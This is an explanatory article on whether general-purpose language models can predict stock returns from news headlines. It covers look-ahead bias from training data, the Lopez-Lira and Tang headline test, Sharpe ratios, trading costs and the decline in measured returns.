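# Can a language model not trained for markets predict stock movements? Look-ahead bias, memorisation and the limits of backtests

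## Language models, stock returns and backtests: what the reader needs to know

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2023, finance researchers have given these models company news, asked whether the share price should rise or fall, and compared the answers with what prices then did. These general models were not trained to predict markets, so any success would be informative to economists who study how fast prices absorb news and to investors who want to trade on it.

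The comparison usually relies on past prices, but a model trained on a large part of the public internet may already have seen reports of those prices. This would be a form of look-ahead bias, an error in which a test uses information that nobody had on the date of the decision.

### One headline, from text to return

Harrow Instruments, a company invented for this example, is listed in New York. On a Tuesday evening, a newswire publishes the headline "Harrow Instruments raises full-year profit forecast".

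| Time | Event | Harrow share price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 16:00 | Market closes | $50.00 |
| Tuesday 18:10 | Headline appears | no trading |
| Wednesday 9:30 | Market opens | $52.00 |
| Wednesday 16:00 | Market closes | $52.26 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, describe a simple way to turn such a headline into a trade. Their prompt tells the model to act as a financial expert and asks whether the headline is good or bad for the company's stock price in the short term. The model gets only the company's name and the headline. It must answer YES for good news, NO for bad news or UNKNOWN if uncertain, then add one sentence of explanation. The researcher converts YES to +1, UNKNOWN to 0 and NO to −1. Harrow's headline gets a YES, so its score is +1 and the researcher buys the stock in the test.

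The test cannot buy Harrow at $50.00, because the market had closed two hours before the headline came out. It buys at the next available price, Wednesday's open of $52.00, and sells at Wednesday's close of $52.26. The return is the change in price (plus any dividend) divided by the starting price, here $0.26 / $52.00, or 0.5%. Traders measure such small amounts in basis points (bp). One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so Harrow returned 50 bp before trading costs. Lopez-Lira and Tang consider assumed costs of 5, 10 and 20 bp for a round trip, meaning a purchase and the later sale. At 10 bp, the Harrow trade returns 40 bp after costs.

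The table contains two price moves, and studies of news trading report both. The 4% jump from $50.00 to $52.00 when the news arrives is the initial reaction. The further 0.5% on Wednesday is the drift, a continued move in the same direction. Someone who learns of the forecast from the headline can usually earn only the drift. A model could therefore label every headline correctly, matching the initial reaction each time, and still offer no profitable trade, because the opening price already reflects the news. A claim that a model "predicts returns" can refer to either move, but the profits available from them are very different.

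A real test has many headlines a day, some good and some bad. Suppose a second invented company, Pell Foods, gets a −1 on the same Wednesday and falls 0.3% between open and close. A trader following the scores sells Pell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, and makes money if the price has dropped. A portfolio that buys the stocks rated good and sells short those rated bad is called a long-short portfolio. With one dollar on each side, this one earns 0.5% on Harrow and 0.3% on Pell, or 0.8% (80 bp) in total. If the whole market had risen by another 1% that day and both stocks with it, Harrow would have gained 1.5% and Pell 0.7%, and the difference would still be 0.8%. The short side cancels the general movement of the market and leaves the difference in return between the stocks rated good and those rated bad. Lopez-Lira and Tang give each stock on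 a side the same weight and rebuild the portfolio every day.

### Measuring the result

One day proves nothing, and an average over many days can hide wild swings. The usual summary is the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe proposed in 1966. It divides the average return above the risk-free rate (what a very safe asset such as a short-term government bill pays) by the standard deviation of that excess return:

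$$S = \frac{\text{average of } (r_p - r_f)}{\text{standard deviation of } (r_p - r_f)}$$

where $r_p$ is the portfolio's return and $r_f$ the risk-free rate. If a portfolio earns on average 5 bp a day above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 80 bp, its daily ratio is 5/80 = 0.0625. Studies normally quote a yearly figure. With 252 trading days in a year, the conversion multiplies the daily ratio by the square root of 252, about 15.9, which gives 0.99 here. Gundersen (2022), in *The Sharpe Ratio*, points out that this shortcut is an approximation. It treats each day's return as an independent draw from one distribution, and it goes wrong if returns on neighbouring days are correlated.

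The ratio also takes no account of where the return came from. A portfolio of shares in a rising market earns money with no skill at all, and so does one that leans towards a style, such as fast-growing companies, in a year that favours it. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what these exposures explain. In the simplest version, with the market as the only exposure,

$$r_p - r_f = \alpha + \beta\,(r_m - r_f) + \varepsilon$$

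Here $r_m$ is the market's return, $\beta$ measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero. Suppose a portfolio earns 12% over a year above the risk-free rate, the market earns 10% above it, and $\beta$ is 1.1. Market exposure accounts for 1.1 × 10% = 11%, leaving an alpha of 1%. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) adds three style terms to this regression: company size, growth and momentum, which is the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. A return that looks like alpha when the regression includes only the market may come from exposure to a style.

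### Training, weights and the knowledge cutoff

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for each possible next token, which *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) writes as $P_\theta(w_n \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it computes these probabilities. Pretraining, the main training stage, repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next in the training text gets a higher probability. Afterwards the weights stay fixed. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model does not go back to its training text when someone uses it, and that what it learned from that text affects its output through the weights.

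The YES for Harrow is a next token that the model's weights made more probable than NO after that prompt. This may be partly because raised forecasts generally go with pleased shareholders in business writing, and partly because of something the model learned from an article about how Harrow's shares fared. A reader can't tell from the YES alone how much either contributed.

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, the training data contain no text. It is often not a single clear date. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only 30 April 2026, but Anthropic distinguishes the end of the training data from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which the page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines as the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1 both fall in June 2026. For the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the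 reliable cutoff is February 2025, but the training data run to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. If a researcher used the earlier date and began a test in March 2025, up to five months of the test period would overlap with the training data. The later date is safer, but it is still the vendor's claim, which researchers can check by measuring what the model recalls.

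### Backtests and out-of-sample tests

A backtest replays past data to find what a forecasting or trading rule would have earned. To backtest the Harrow rule, a researcher gathers several years of headlines with their publication times, sends each to the model, and works out the trades from recorded prices. A short computation can cover years of trading, and the researcher can run it again with a different model or prompt. A live test, in which the model trades as events unfold, cannot be rerun. As Wang notes, a model released next year can never trade on the days when today's models competed.

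An out-of-sample test uses data that wasn't used to build the rule being tested. Researchers usually choose a rule using one period, say 2000 to 2015, and test it on a later one. This protects against a rule that fits chance patterns in the data used to choose it.

Pretraining is part of building the headline rule, because the model's weights determine every answer. For a model with a 2025 cutoff, a headline from 2019 therefore lies inside the sample, even if the researcher only wrote a prompt, fitted nothing to stock returns and never looked at 2019 prices. The test period is fully fresh only if it is a clean window, meaning that it lies wholly after the model's cutoff.

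### Later information in the inputs, later information in the weights

Future information can enter a backtest through the inputs given to the model. This can happen with any forecasting method, even a spreadsheet with no AI. In a typical error that Wang describes, a headline comes out at 16:05, five minutes after the close, and the database files it by calendar date next to that day's closing price. The backtest then "buys" at 16:00 on news from 16:05. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, mention a similar error in economics, where fourth-quarter data get into a regression that is supposed to forecast from the third quarter. Models that search for documents carry a further risk. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that later material can get past a date filter because web pages often carry wrong dates. These errors are tedious to find, but a careful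 person can find them by checking the time of each input.

Look-ahead bias can also enter through the model's weights, where checking the inputs will not reveal it. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this parametric look-ahead bias ("parameters" is another word for weights). Chen and colleagues, who study both language models and models of numerical series, give an example. A researcher makes a forecast for January 2010 using returns up to December 2009. The inputs contain no later information, but the model was trained on data through 2015, so six further years of market data helped shape the rule that turns those inputs into a forecast. A sound backtest therefore needs one cutoff for the inputs and another for the training data, both before the period being forecast.

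With text, later information enters the weights in a very ordinary way. Newspapers print the news and then print what the market made of it. A model whose training text includes both the Harrow headline and the following week's "Harrow shares extend gains" can learn the event and its outcome together. (A report of the 4% jump alone would be less of a problem, since anyone trading at Wednesday's open can see that jump too. Reports of what happened after the open are the ones that turn a backtest into fiction.)

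A model's weights can introduce look-ahead bias without storing any particular article. Lopez-Lira and colleagues ask what happens when a model classifies the sentiment of a 2007 article about housing. The article might report firm demand for new homes and mention, lower down, that more borrowers are falling behind on their mortgages. For a model trained only on text up to 2007, the most probable label may well be "optimistic". For a model whose training text covers 2008, it may be "negative", because that text includes thousands of accounts in which late mortgage payments came before a financial crisis. Both models receive the same correctly dated article, which contains nothing written after 2007, so the difference comes from their weights. An analyst who reread the article today and called it ominous would not be showing foresight, and the second model is in much the same position.

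Look-ahead bias does not affect every task. Lopez-Lira and colleagues propose asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Hindsight would not change how an analyst extracts names, dates and reported figures or identifies the language of a text, but it would change how the analyst judges tone or picks out what is important. Some tasks that look like extraction also depend on hindsight. Listing the risks mentioned in a 2007 earnings call, the conference in which managers discuss results with investors, seems mechanical, yet what counts as a risk depends on knowing which worries came true. Labelling a headline good or bad for a share price is the same sort of judgement, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, for periods before the cutoff, nobody can tell memory from skill using a model's answers alone.

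Exposure to later information does not necessarily make a backtest look better. Chen and colleagues treat the exposure and its effect on measured accuracy as separate questions. In the housing article example, the label "negative" was right about 2008, but the return on a one-day trade in the spring of 2007 depends on the next day's price, and a homebuilder's shares could easily have risen that day. A trade based on hindsight about the crisis would then have lost money, even though the backtest was contaminated.

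## Why a model trained only on text could predict returns

Look-ahead bias can make a useless model look good, but a real signal may still lie underneath it. The argument for expecting one has four premises:

1. News bears on what a company is worth.
2. Pretraining text describes events together with their consequences, often including what the share price did. A model that learns to predict the next word therefore picks up general regularities about which events help shareholders and which hurt them.
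3. The model can apply these regularities to a headline it has never seen.
4. Prices do not absorb every piece of news at once.

If all four hold, the model's answer will tend to match the direction of the price's remaining move, so it could predict the drift. There would be no drift if prices absorbed all information immediately.

### From training text to a new headline

News can affect a company's value, but much of the daily flow hardly does. Lopez-Lira and Tang sorted 81,700 overnight headlines by topic and multiplied the score from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, by the stock's return. A positive product means the price moved in the direction the score indicated. In the initial reaction, the product averaged 337 bp for earnings and revenue announcements and 16 bp, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for notices of shareholder lawsuits. Law firms often publish these notices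 after a share price has fallen, so the notices may contain little new information.

Training text plausibly also teaches a model how share prices tend to respond to events. A company that bids for another usually offers more than the market price, and a newspaper report of the bid will usually mention that the target's shares jumped. A model gets better at predicting the word after "shares in the target" by linking bids to jumps, without anyone having to label bids as good news.

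But a model learns investors' mistakes as well as their knowledge from business writing. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) gave a language model the recent monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and asked for the next month's return. The forecasts extrapolated recent returns, as people's forecasts tend to do. Newspapers also mainly report the price move that came with the news, and seldom the further move a day later. A model trained on them therefore learns something closer to the initial reaction, and will predict the later move correctly only when it goes in the same direction.

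A language model can apply a regularity it has learned to a new event. Lopez-Lira and Tang give an example from December 2023, more than two years after the training data of their GPT-4 version end. GPT-4 was asked whether the headline "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback" was good or bad for Humana. It answered that the news was bad, because Humana's shares could lose the takeover premium investors had been expecting. A commercial sentiment score rated the same headline clearly positive for Humana, at 0.65. GPT-4's answer requires working out that Humana was the target, that the buyback was Cigna's, and that a target's price tends to fall when the bidder leaves. Lopez-Lira and Tang chose the example, so it shows only that such a transfer can happen.

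### Whether prices leave anything to predict

The most serious objection is to the premise that prices adjust slowly. The economist Eugene Fama's 1970 version of the efficient-market hypothesis holds that prices quickly reflect all public information, which includes headlines. If the opening price already reflects a headline, the next move depends on news that has not happened yet. Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same objection in *LEAF*, a benchmark of forecasting tasks dated after the models' training, but add that markets can still underreact to complex or very important news.

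Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz gave the standard theoretical reply in 1980. Gathering and interpreting information costs money. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody could earn that money back, so nobody would do the work and the information would never get into prices. Some mispricing therefore has to remain so that the people who do this work can cover their costs.

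This reply implies only that someone earns a reward for processing information. That reward need not come from reading headlines, and competition should shrink it until it just covers the costs of those who do the work. A language model matters mainly because it makes reading much cheaper. Someone whose costs fall far below everyone else's could profit for a while from mispricing that was previously too small to be worth trading on.

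Whether such mispricing exists seems to depend on the kind of news. The table gives Lopez-Lira and Tang's average products of GPT-4's score and the return.

| Topic of headline | Initial reaction (bp) | Drift (bp) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings and revenue | 336.7 | −4.7 |
| Clinical trials | 308.5 | −11.4 |
| Strategic partnerships | 92.7 | 4.3 |
| Healthcare conferences | 103.5 | 34.2 |
| Insider share transactions | 71.4 | 26.3 |
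| Dividends | 45.5 | 22.3 |
| All topics | 129.7 | 9.3 |

The drift figures for earnings, clinical trials and partnerships are indistinguishable from zero, and the others are statistically significant. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that markets quickly absorb clear, quantifiable news but are slow with news that requires complex synthesis. The dividend result does not fit this explanation well. "Waterstone Financial Declares Regular Quarterly Cash Dividend" needs no synthesis, and on dividend news GPT-4's advantage over its weaker predecessor GPT-3.5 was only 0.9 bp of drift. Investors may overlook such news, or may find the gain too small to be worth a trade. The average drift over all topics is slightly less than the cost of a round trip at 10 bp.

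LEAF provides more recent evidence, from news published between April and September 2026. Tan and colleagues gave language models recent prices and news for 30 large companies and asked them to rate, on five levels, how predictable each stock's next move was. The possible outcomes were up, down and roughly unchanged, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. When predicting one day ahead, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 35.3% of cases at its lowest confidence level and 52.2% at its highest. Without the news, its accuracy was no better at the highest level (34.8%) than at the lowest (39.3%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed a weaker pattern, rising from 34.0% to 42.9%. These results are roughly what one would expect if prices take at least a day to fully reflect some news and a model can sometimes tell which news. They don't show that trading on the predictions would be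 profitable, because accuracy doesn't account for the size of the moves or the cost of trading.

### The theory of Lopez-Lira and Tang

Lopez-Lira and Tang also built a small theoretical market to explain where a language model's profit could come from. It contains one asset, which pays an uncertain dividend at the end, and two groups of investors. Attentive investors work out much of what a piece of news implies as soon as it arrives, while inattentive investors grasp only part of it at first and the rest a little later.

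Before the news, everyone expects a dividend of $\bar{d}$, and that is the price. The news is a signal $s$, equal to the asset's true expected dividend plus an error. All investors see the same signal, but they extract different amounts of information from it. The theory measures information by precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. If the news contains a total precision of $\tau_S$, then

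$$\tau_A = \gamma_A \tau_S, \qquad \tau_I = \omega\,\tau_A, \qquad \tau_L = \lambda(c,k)\,\tau_S$$

Here $\tau_A$, $\tau_I$ and $\tau_L$ are what attentive investors, inattentive investors (at first) and a language model extract, respectively. The fractions $\gamma_A$ and $\omega$ lie between 0 and 1. The language model's fraction $\lambda$ falls with the complexity of the news, $c$, and rises with the size of the model, $k$. Each increase in size adds less to $\lambda$, but larger models handle complex news better.

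Each party then combines the old expectation with the signal by Bayes' rule. With $\tau_d$ for the precision of the old expectation, party $j$ values the asset at

$$\mu_j = \frac{\tau_d\,\bar{d} + \tau_j\,s}{\tau_d + \tau_j}$$

Suppose a stock is priced at $50, the signal is $54, $\tau_d$ and $\tau_A$ both equal 1, and $\tau_I$ equals one third. Attentive investors then value the stock at $52 and inattentive investors at $51. The market price is an average of these valuations, weighted by how many investors each group has and how strongly they trade. With equal weights, it is $51.50. Later the inattentive investors catch up and the price moves, on average, to $52. The initial reaction is $1.50 and the drift is 50 cents.

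Attentive investors can see this coming, but in the theory, noise trading deters them from immediately buying enough to push the price to $52. Noise trading is buying and selling unrelated to the asset's value, and it may push the price down just when attentive investors want to sell. Because they dislike risk, attentive investors take limited positions, and part of the gap remains. Without noise traders, they would trade so heavily that the drift would disappear.

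Suppose a researcher trades on a language model's valuation, buying when it is above the market price and selling short when it is below. At first, nobody else uses the model. If its precision is 0.5, it values the stock at $51.33, so the researcher sells short at $51.50 and loses money when the price rises to $52. This happens even though the model extracts more information than the inattentive investors did, because the market price already reflects the attentive investors' view. To be more accurate than that price, the model needs a precision above 0.6 in this example.

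For a given market and complexity of news, there is thus a minimum model size, which Lopez-Lira and Tang call $k^*$, below which the strategy is not profitable on average. This minimum is higher when more investors are attentive, when investors of either kind are better informed, and when there are more traders. It is lower when there is more noise or investors are more risk-averse. Following Grossman and Stiglitz, the model assumes that investors become attentive until the gain no longer covers the cost. That cost is higher for bad news, because acting on it may require short selling, which many funds cannot do. The theory therefore predicts more drift after bad news and in small or illiquid stocks. Lopez-Lira and Tang's headline test found more drift after bad news and in small stocks.

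The theory explains how a profit could arise, but it assumes that prices underreact, so it isn't evidence that they do. It also assumes that inattentive investors always catch up later and that nobody reads the news with a bias, so in the theory the price never overshoots and falls back.

The threshold also depends on traders acting on a dollar valuation, whereas the YES-or-NO prompt in the headline test gives only a direction. In the example above, anyone who bought because the news was good would have earned the 50 cents, however poor their estimate of its value. A weak model can still fail the headline test by getting the direction wrong or by earning less than its trading costs.

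### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose a language model with a precision of 0.7 values the stock at $51.65. While the market price is $51.50, buying on that valuation makes money. If all the inattentive investors adopt the same model, their valuation rises from $51 to $51.65 and, with the weights still equal, the price rises to about $51.82. The model's valuation is now below the price, and trading on it loses money. If the model they adopt is as good as the attentive investors, everyone values the stock at $52 and the price moves there immediately, leaving no drift to profit from even though the model's valuation is accurate.

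Lopez-Lira and Tang prove that mispricing falls as investors, whether attentive or inattentive, adopt a model that extracts more information than they do. Profits from the model's signal can rise and fall as adoption spreads. The theory leaves out errors that all users share. If a popular model misread a type of headline, its users would push prices in the same wrong direction, and someone who noticed could profit by trading against them.

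"Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?" reports that the yearly Sharpe ratio of its GPT-4 strategy fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. It presents this decline as suggestive evidence that investors were adopting language models. The timing only partly supports this reading, because the largest fall came between 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022. The 2021 figure also rests on only 64 days of news. The later declines are compatible with adoption, but also with chance or a change in the market.

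### Understanding, regularity and recall

The argument so far assumes that the model uses only the headline and general knowledge. In a backtest, it may also remember what happened next. Another invented company, Tarn Biologics, can help separate these possibilities. The headline is "Tarn Biologics to sell 10 million new shares at $18", and the model answers NO.

The model may have understood the text. "Sell" here refers to the company's own shares, not its products, so a program that counts positive words could easily get it wrong. The model may also have applied the general rule that share prices tend to fall when companies announce such offerings. Or it may have recalled the outcome from a training article reporting that Tarn shares fell for the rest of that week. In each case, the answer is NO, and the backtest shows the same short sale and profit.

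They can't all operate at all times, however:

| What the model may use | Headline from 2019, training text to 2025 | Headline from 2019, training text to 2018 | Headline published after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of the text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General regularity | Yes, including those that emerged after 2019 | Only those visible by 2018 | Yes, if it still holds |
| Recall of Tarn's outcome | Possibly | No | No |

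Only understanding of the text and regularities that were already visible at the time can help a model predict how a stock will react to tomorrow's headline. Recall cannot help because the model has not seen the outcome, however much recall added to returns in the backtest.

Regularities learned from text can carry hindsight even when the model has no memory of the stock in question, as with the 2007 housing article. Given a January 2020 headline about a new virus, a model trained on text up to 2025 could favour a maker of video-call software that rarely appeared in its training data. A test that looks only for remembered outcomes would miss this. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, for instance, adds a separate recall question, with the possible answers up, down and unknown, to test for memory of the outcome itself.

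A model that can tell a share offering from a sales report today will still be able to do so in five years, but a regularity in how prices respond to news can fade as other traders learn to exploit it.

### Numbers without text

A separate claim is that language models can extend a series of numbers without any news. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote each series as a string of digits separated by commas, had a model continue the string about 20 times and took the median as the forecast. They did not train the models on the series. Ranked by average error, GPT-3 and Llama 2, two general language models, came first or second on each of several standard collections of series.

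Gruver and colleagues' explanation is that language models tend to continue a sequence in simple, repetitive ways. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6 the likely next number is 1.0, and after 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4 it is 5.8, another 1.4 higher. Road traffic and electricity demand repeat from day to day and week to week. Share prices have no comparable rhythm, because traders would exploit one as soon as they noticed it. Gruver and colleagues checked that memorisation could not explain their results, using three series recorded after GPT-3's training. Only one was a stock, the chipmaker TSMC, and the test covered its last 30 closing prices of 2022, about six weeks, which is too little to support a claim about markets.

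Later work raised doubts, even outside finance, about how much the language model contributes to forecasts. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) describes a way to test forecasting systems built around a language model: remove the language model, or replace it with a small untrained component, and train the rest of the system as before. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence from such experiments mixed. In one study it describes, accuracy stayed the same or improved without the language model.

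The results for share prices are poor. Tan and colleagues gave current language models 14 days of closing prices for large US companies and asked them to predict the next three. Repeating the last price gave an average error of 2.54%, while the language models' errors ranged from 2.68% to 2.97%. Even with news added, the best model's error was 2.61%. Tan and colleagues conclude that forecasting exact market prices is infeasible.

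Models pretrained on numerical series instead of text have also done poorly. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Franklin, 2026) tested several of them on five large US stocks. Only two combinations of model and stock beat a forecast of zero return by a statistically reliable margin. The paper notes that published forecasts typically explain less than 1% of the variation in daily returns, so even a very good forecaster would look nearly useless on this measure.

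Past prices can still be useful despite that low ceiling, because a portfolio needs only a rough ranking of many stocks. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) applied CatBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, to past returns of US stocks. It predicted the direction correctly about 51% of the time and explained essentially none of the variation in returns, but its long-short portfolio had a yearly Sharpe ratio between 5.7 and 6.7 before trading costs. Chronos, a numerical model used as released, reached at most 2.9 in the main comparison, and a version trained from scratch on financial data reached 5.4. Trading costs remove much of these gains, and every strategy in the paper's cost tables lost money at 40 basis points. The infeasibility that Tan and colleagues report applies to price levels, so a weak signal for ranking stocks can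 still exist.

A language model shown only prices can also draw on memory. Tan and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether large stocks would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day, again with a one-in-three chance of guessing right. It was right 66.9% of the time on prices from January 2023 to June 2024, which its training data could cover, and 37.3% of the time on prices from October 2025 to April 2026, after its training. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell less, from 44.7% to 37.8%. The researchers attribute the drop to memorised data, and only the prices in the test could have prompted the recall.

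## The headline test: scoring news published after the model's training

Recall like Gemini's could also inflate the results of a test on headlines. Lopez-Lira and Tang guard against this by giving GPT-4 only headlines published after its training data end. Their experiment has become the usual template for such tests. The first version of their paper appeared in April 2023, and the October 2025 revision covers a much longer period.

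### Setting up the test

Lopez-Lira and Tang used a fixed snapshot of GPT-4 from March 2023, whose training data stop in September 2021. They collected 159,137 headlines about 4,123 US companies, dated October 2021 to May 2024. About two thirds are press releases and the rest are news articles.

The researchers dropped headlines that only report a price move, such as "Harrow shares jump 8%", because these reveal what the price did. They also dropped near-duplicates and repeats of an event from the previous 90 days, and kept only stories mainly about the company in question. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero, so that it always picks the most probable word and a rerun gives nearly the same scores.

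Each company gets one combined score per day, however many headlines it has. The trade then depends on when the news came out:

| News published | Initial reaction | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight (after 16:00 or before 9:00) | Previous close to the open | Open to close |
| During trading (9:30 to 16:00) | Previous close to 15 minutes after the headline | Close to the next day's close |

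The 9:00 limit leaves half an hour to score the morning's headlines and send the orders. About 82% of the headlines are overnight news.

### What GPT-4 got right

| Long-short portfolio | Overnight, initial reaction | Overnight, drift | Intraday, initial reaction | Intraday, drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days with a positive return | 93.3% | 58.1% | 88.8% | 54.7% |
| Average daily return | 3.06% | 0.34% | 4.44% | 0.50% |
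| Yearly Sharpe ratio before costs | not tradable | 2.97 | not tradable | 2.63 |

The 93.3% is the share of days on which the whole portfolio would have made money. The share of headlines that GPT-4 labelled correctly could be far lower. If GPT-4 gets six stocks right and four wrong, and all ten move by 2%, the average gain is 0.4% and the day counts as a success. The overnight portfolio held 69 stocks long and 20 short on an average day, so gains on correct predictions could offset losses on many wrong ones.

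The initial reaction to intraday news is measured from the previous close, so it includes price moves from before the headline appeared. These figures still show that GPT-4 usually understood whether the news was good or bad for the stock.

The drift averaged 34 basis points (bp) on the day after overnight news and another 19 bp the day after that, then faded. Of the 34 bp, 26 came from shorting stocks with bad news and 8 from buying stocks with good news.

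Company size matters even more. After bad news, companies in the smallest third of the sample fell a further 70 bp on average and those in the middle third 18 bp, while those in the largest third rose 6 bp. A portfolio that weights each company by its market value, so that large companies dominate, had a Sharpe ratio of just 0.56. In the largest third alone, the ratio was 0.06 even with equal weights, so the strategy offered essentially nothing to an investor who can trade only large companies.

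The drift also comes from a narrow range of news. Multiplying each topic's average drift by its number of headlines shows that reports of insiders trading their own company's shares account for about 58% of the total, and dividend announcements for another 20%. A typical insider headline is "Dir Trainor Sells 14700 Of Paymentus Holdings Inc". Interpreting it takes little more than knowing that a director's sale is usually a worse sign than a purchase.

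### Does a larger model help?

Lopez-Lira and Tang ran the same headlines through 11 other models and concluded that only large ones can predict returns. The table gives yearly Sharpe ratios for the overnight drift, before costs. "Small" companies are those below the 20th percentile of market value on the New York Stock Exchange.

| Model | All stocks | Small | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2.97 | 2.38 | 2.77 |
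| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.26 | 1.54 |
| DistilBART | 1.26 | 0.32 | 2.95 |
| BART-Large | 1.05 | 0.22 | 3.32 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 0.97 | 0.38 | 1.45 |
| GPT-2 | −0.11 | −0.52 | 0.20 |
| FinBERT | −0.33 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| GPT-1 | −0.64 | −1.12 | 0.07 |

The first column fits their conclusion fairly well, but the last doesn't. Outside the small companies, BART-Large did better than GPT-4, even though its roughly 400 million weights are a tiny fraction of the number usually estimated for GPT-4. GPT-4's overall lead comes from small stocks, which are the hardest to trade.

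The comparison has other weaknesses. GPT-1 and GPT-2 cannot follow instructions, so Lopez-Lira and Tang had them complete a sentence about the share price and counted words such as "soar" and "plummet" in the result. A poor score may reflect this workaround as much as a failure to understand the news. Llama 2's training data run to September 2022, a year into the test, so its results may be too good. GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4's 93% on the initial reaction, but its short side held only six stocks on an average day, which made its returns more erratic.

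*The Wall Street Neophyte* (2023), an early study that used tweets and past prices instead of headlines, found much less predictive ability. It asked ChatGPT for the direction of the next price move, and ChatGPT struggled to beat logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method. Lopez-Lira and Tang attribute this to ChatGPT's weakness with numbers, though the inputs also included text.

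### What trading costs leave

Suppose a trader puts $10,000 on each side of the portfolio every morning and closes everything at the end of the day. That takes four fills, or executed orders, because the trader buys and then sells the good-news stocks, and shorts and then buys back the bad-news stocks. The average daily profit of 34 bp is $34. If each fill costs 8.5 bp, or $8.50, the four together cost $34, which cancels the profit.

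This break-even point, 17 bp for a round trip, agrees with Lopez-Lira and Tang's own calculations:

| Cost per round trip | Average daily return | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 bp | 33.6 bp | 2.97 |
| 5 bp | 24.1 bp | 2.13 |
| 10 bp | 14.6 bp | 1.29 |
| 20 bp | −4.5 bp | −0.39 |

On a $10 share, 8.5 bp is less than one cent. Lopez-Lira and Tang point out that their trades take place in the opening and closing auctions, where everyone gets the same price, so the trader doesn't pay a gap between buying and selling prices. The remaining costs are commissions and the effect of the trader's own orders on the price. That effect tends to be largest in small stocks, where most of the profit is. The calculation leaves out the fee the trader pays to borrow shares for short selling, which can be high for small companies with bad news.

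Trading less hardly helps. When Lopez-Lira and Tang moved only a quarter of the way towards each day's new portfolio, turnover fell by about three quarters, but the portfolio also lost most of its exposure to the signal. With trading costs of 10 bp, the Sharpe ratio rose only from 1.29 to 1.34. They conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the drift.

### Why did the returns fall?

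The Sharpe ratio also fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 1.22 in early 2024, which the average doesn't show. Judging that decline requires knowing how uncertain each figure is. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years of data, and the 95% range is about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

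| Period | Trading days | Sharpe ratio | Approximate 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October to December 2021 | 64 | 6.54 | 2.6 to 10.4 |
| 2022 | 251 | 3.68 | 1.7 to 5.6 |
| 2023 | 250 | 2.33 | 0.4 to 4.3 |
| January to May 2024 | 105 | 1.22 | −1.8 to 4.3 |

The gap between the first and last periods is about 2.1 standard errors, which would be unusual if nothing had changed. Excluding the 64 days of 2021 leaves a gap of only 1.3 standard errors between 2022 and 2024, which chance could easily produce.

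The decline was largest before ChatGPT's release, which fits poorly with the explanation Lopez-Lira and Tang favour, wider use of language models. They acknowledge that changing market conditions could have contributed. For instance, the heavy fall in shares of small, unprofitable companies in late 2021 and 2022 may have made the drift after bad news unusually strong.

There is also evidence of a longer decline. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) tested several ways of predicting returns from news between 2004 and 2025, some with language models and some without. The performance of both kinds generally fell over the period. Traders using language models could have weakened both kinds of signal, but only in the last few years. The earlier decline must have had another cause, perhaps faster trading or cheaper data.

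An imprecise training cutoff would produce the same pattern. If some text from after September 2021 got into GPT-4's training or later fine-tuning, it would probably cover the final months of 2021 more than 2023. Memory would then help most at the start of the test and less later on, which would match the decline in the Sharpe ratio.

Lopez-Lira and Tang tried to rule this out by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. They reasoned that if GPT-4 remembered later events, its lead should shrink as the test moved away from the cutoff. Instead, its lead in predicting drift grew from −0.4 bp in 2021 to 8.9 bp in 2023, then fell to 3.7 bp in 2024. This is some evidence against a leak that affected GPT-4 alone. But OpenAI made both models and released the two snapshots in the same month. If both had seen similar late text, the effect would cancel out in the comparison. The check also measures drift from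 the close to the next open, whereas the overnight strategy earns its return between the open and the close.

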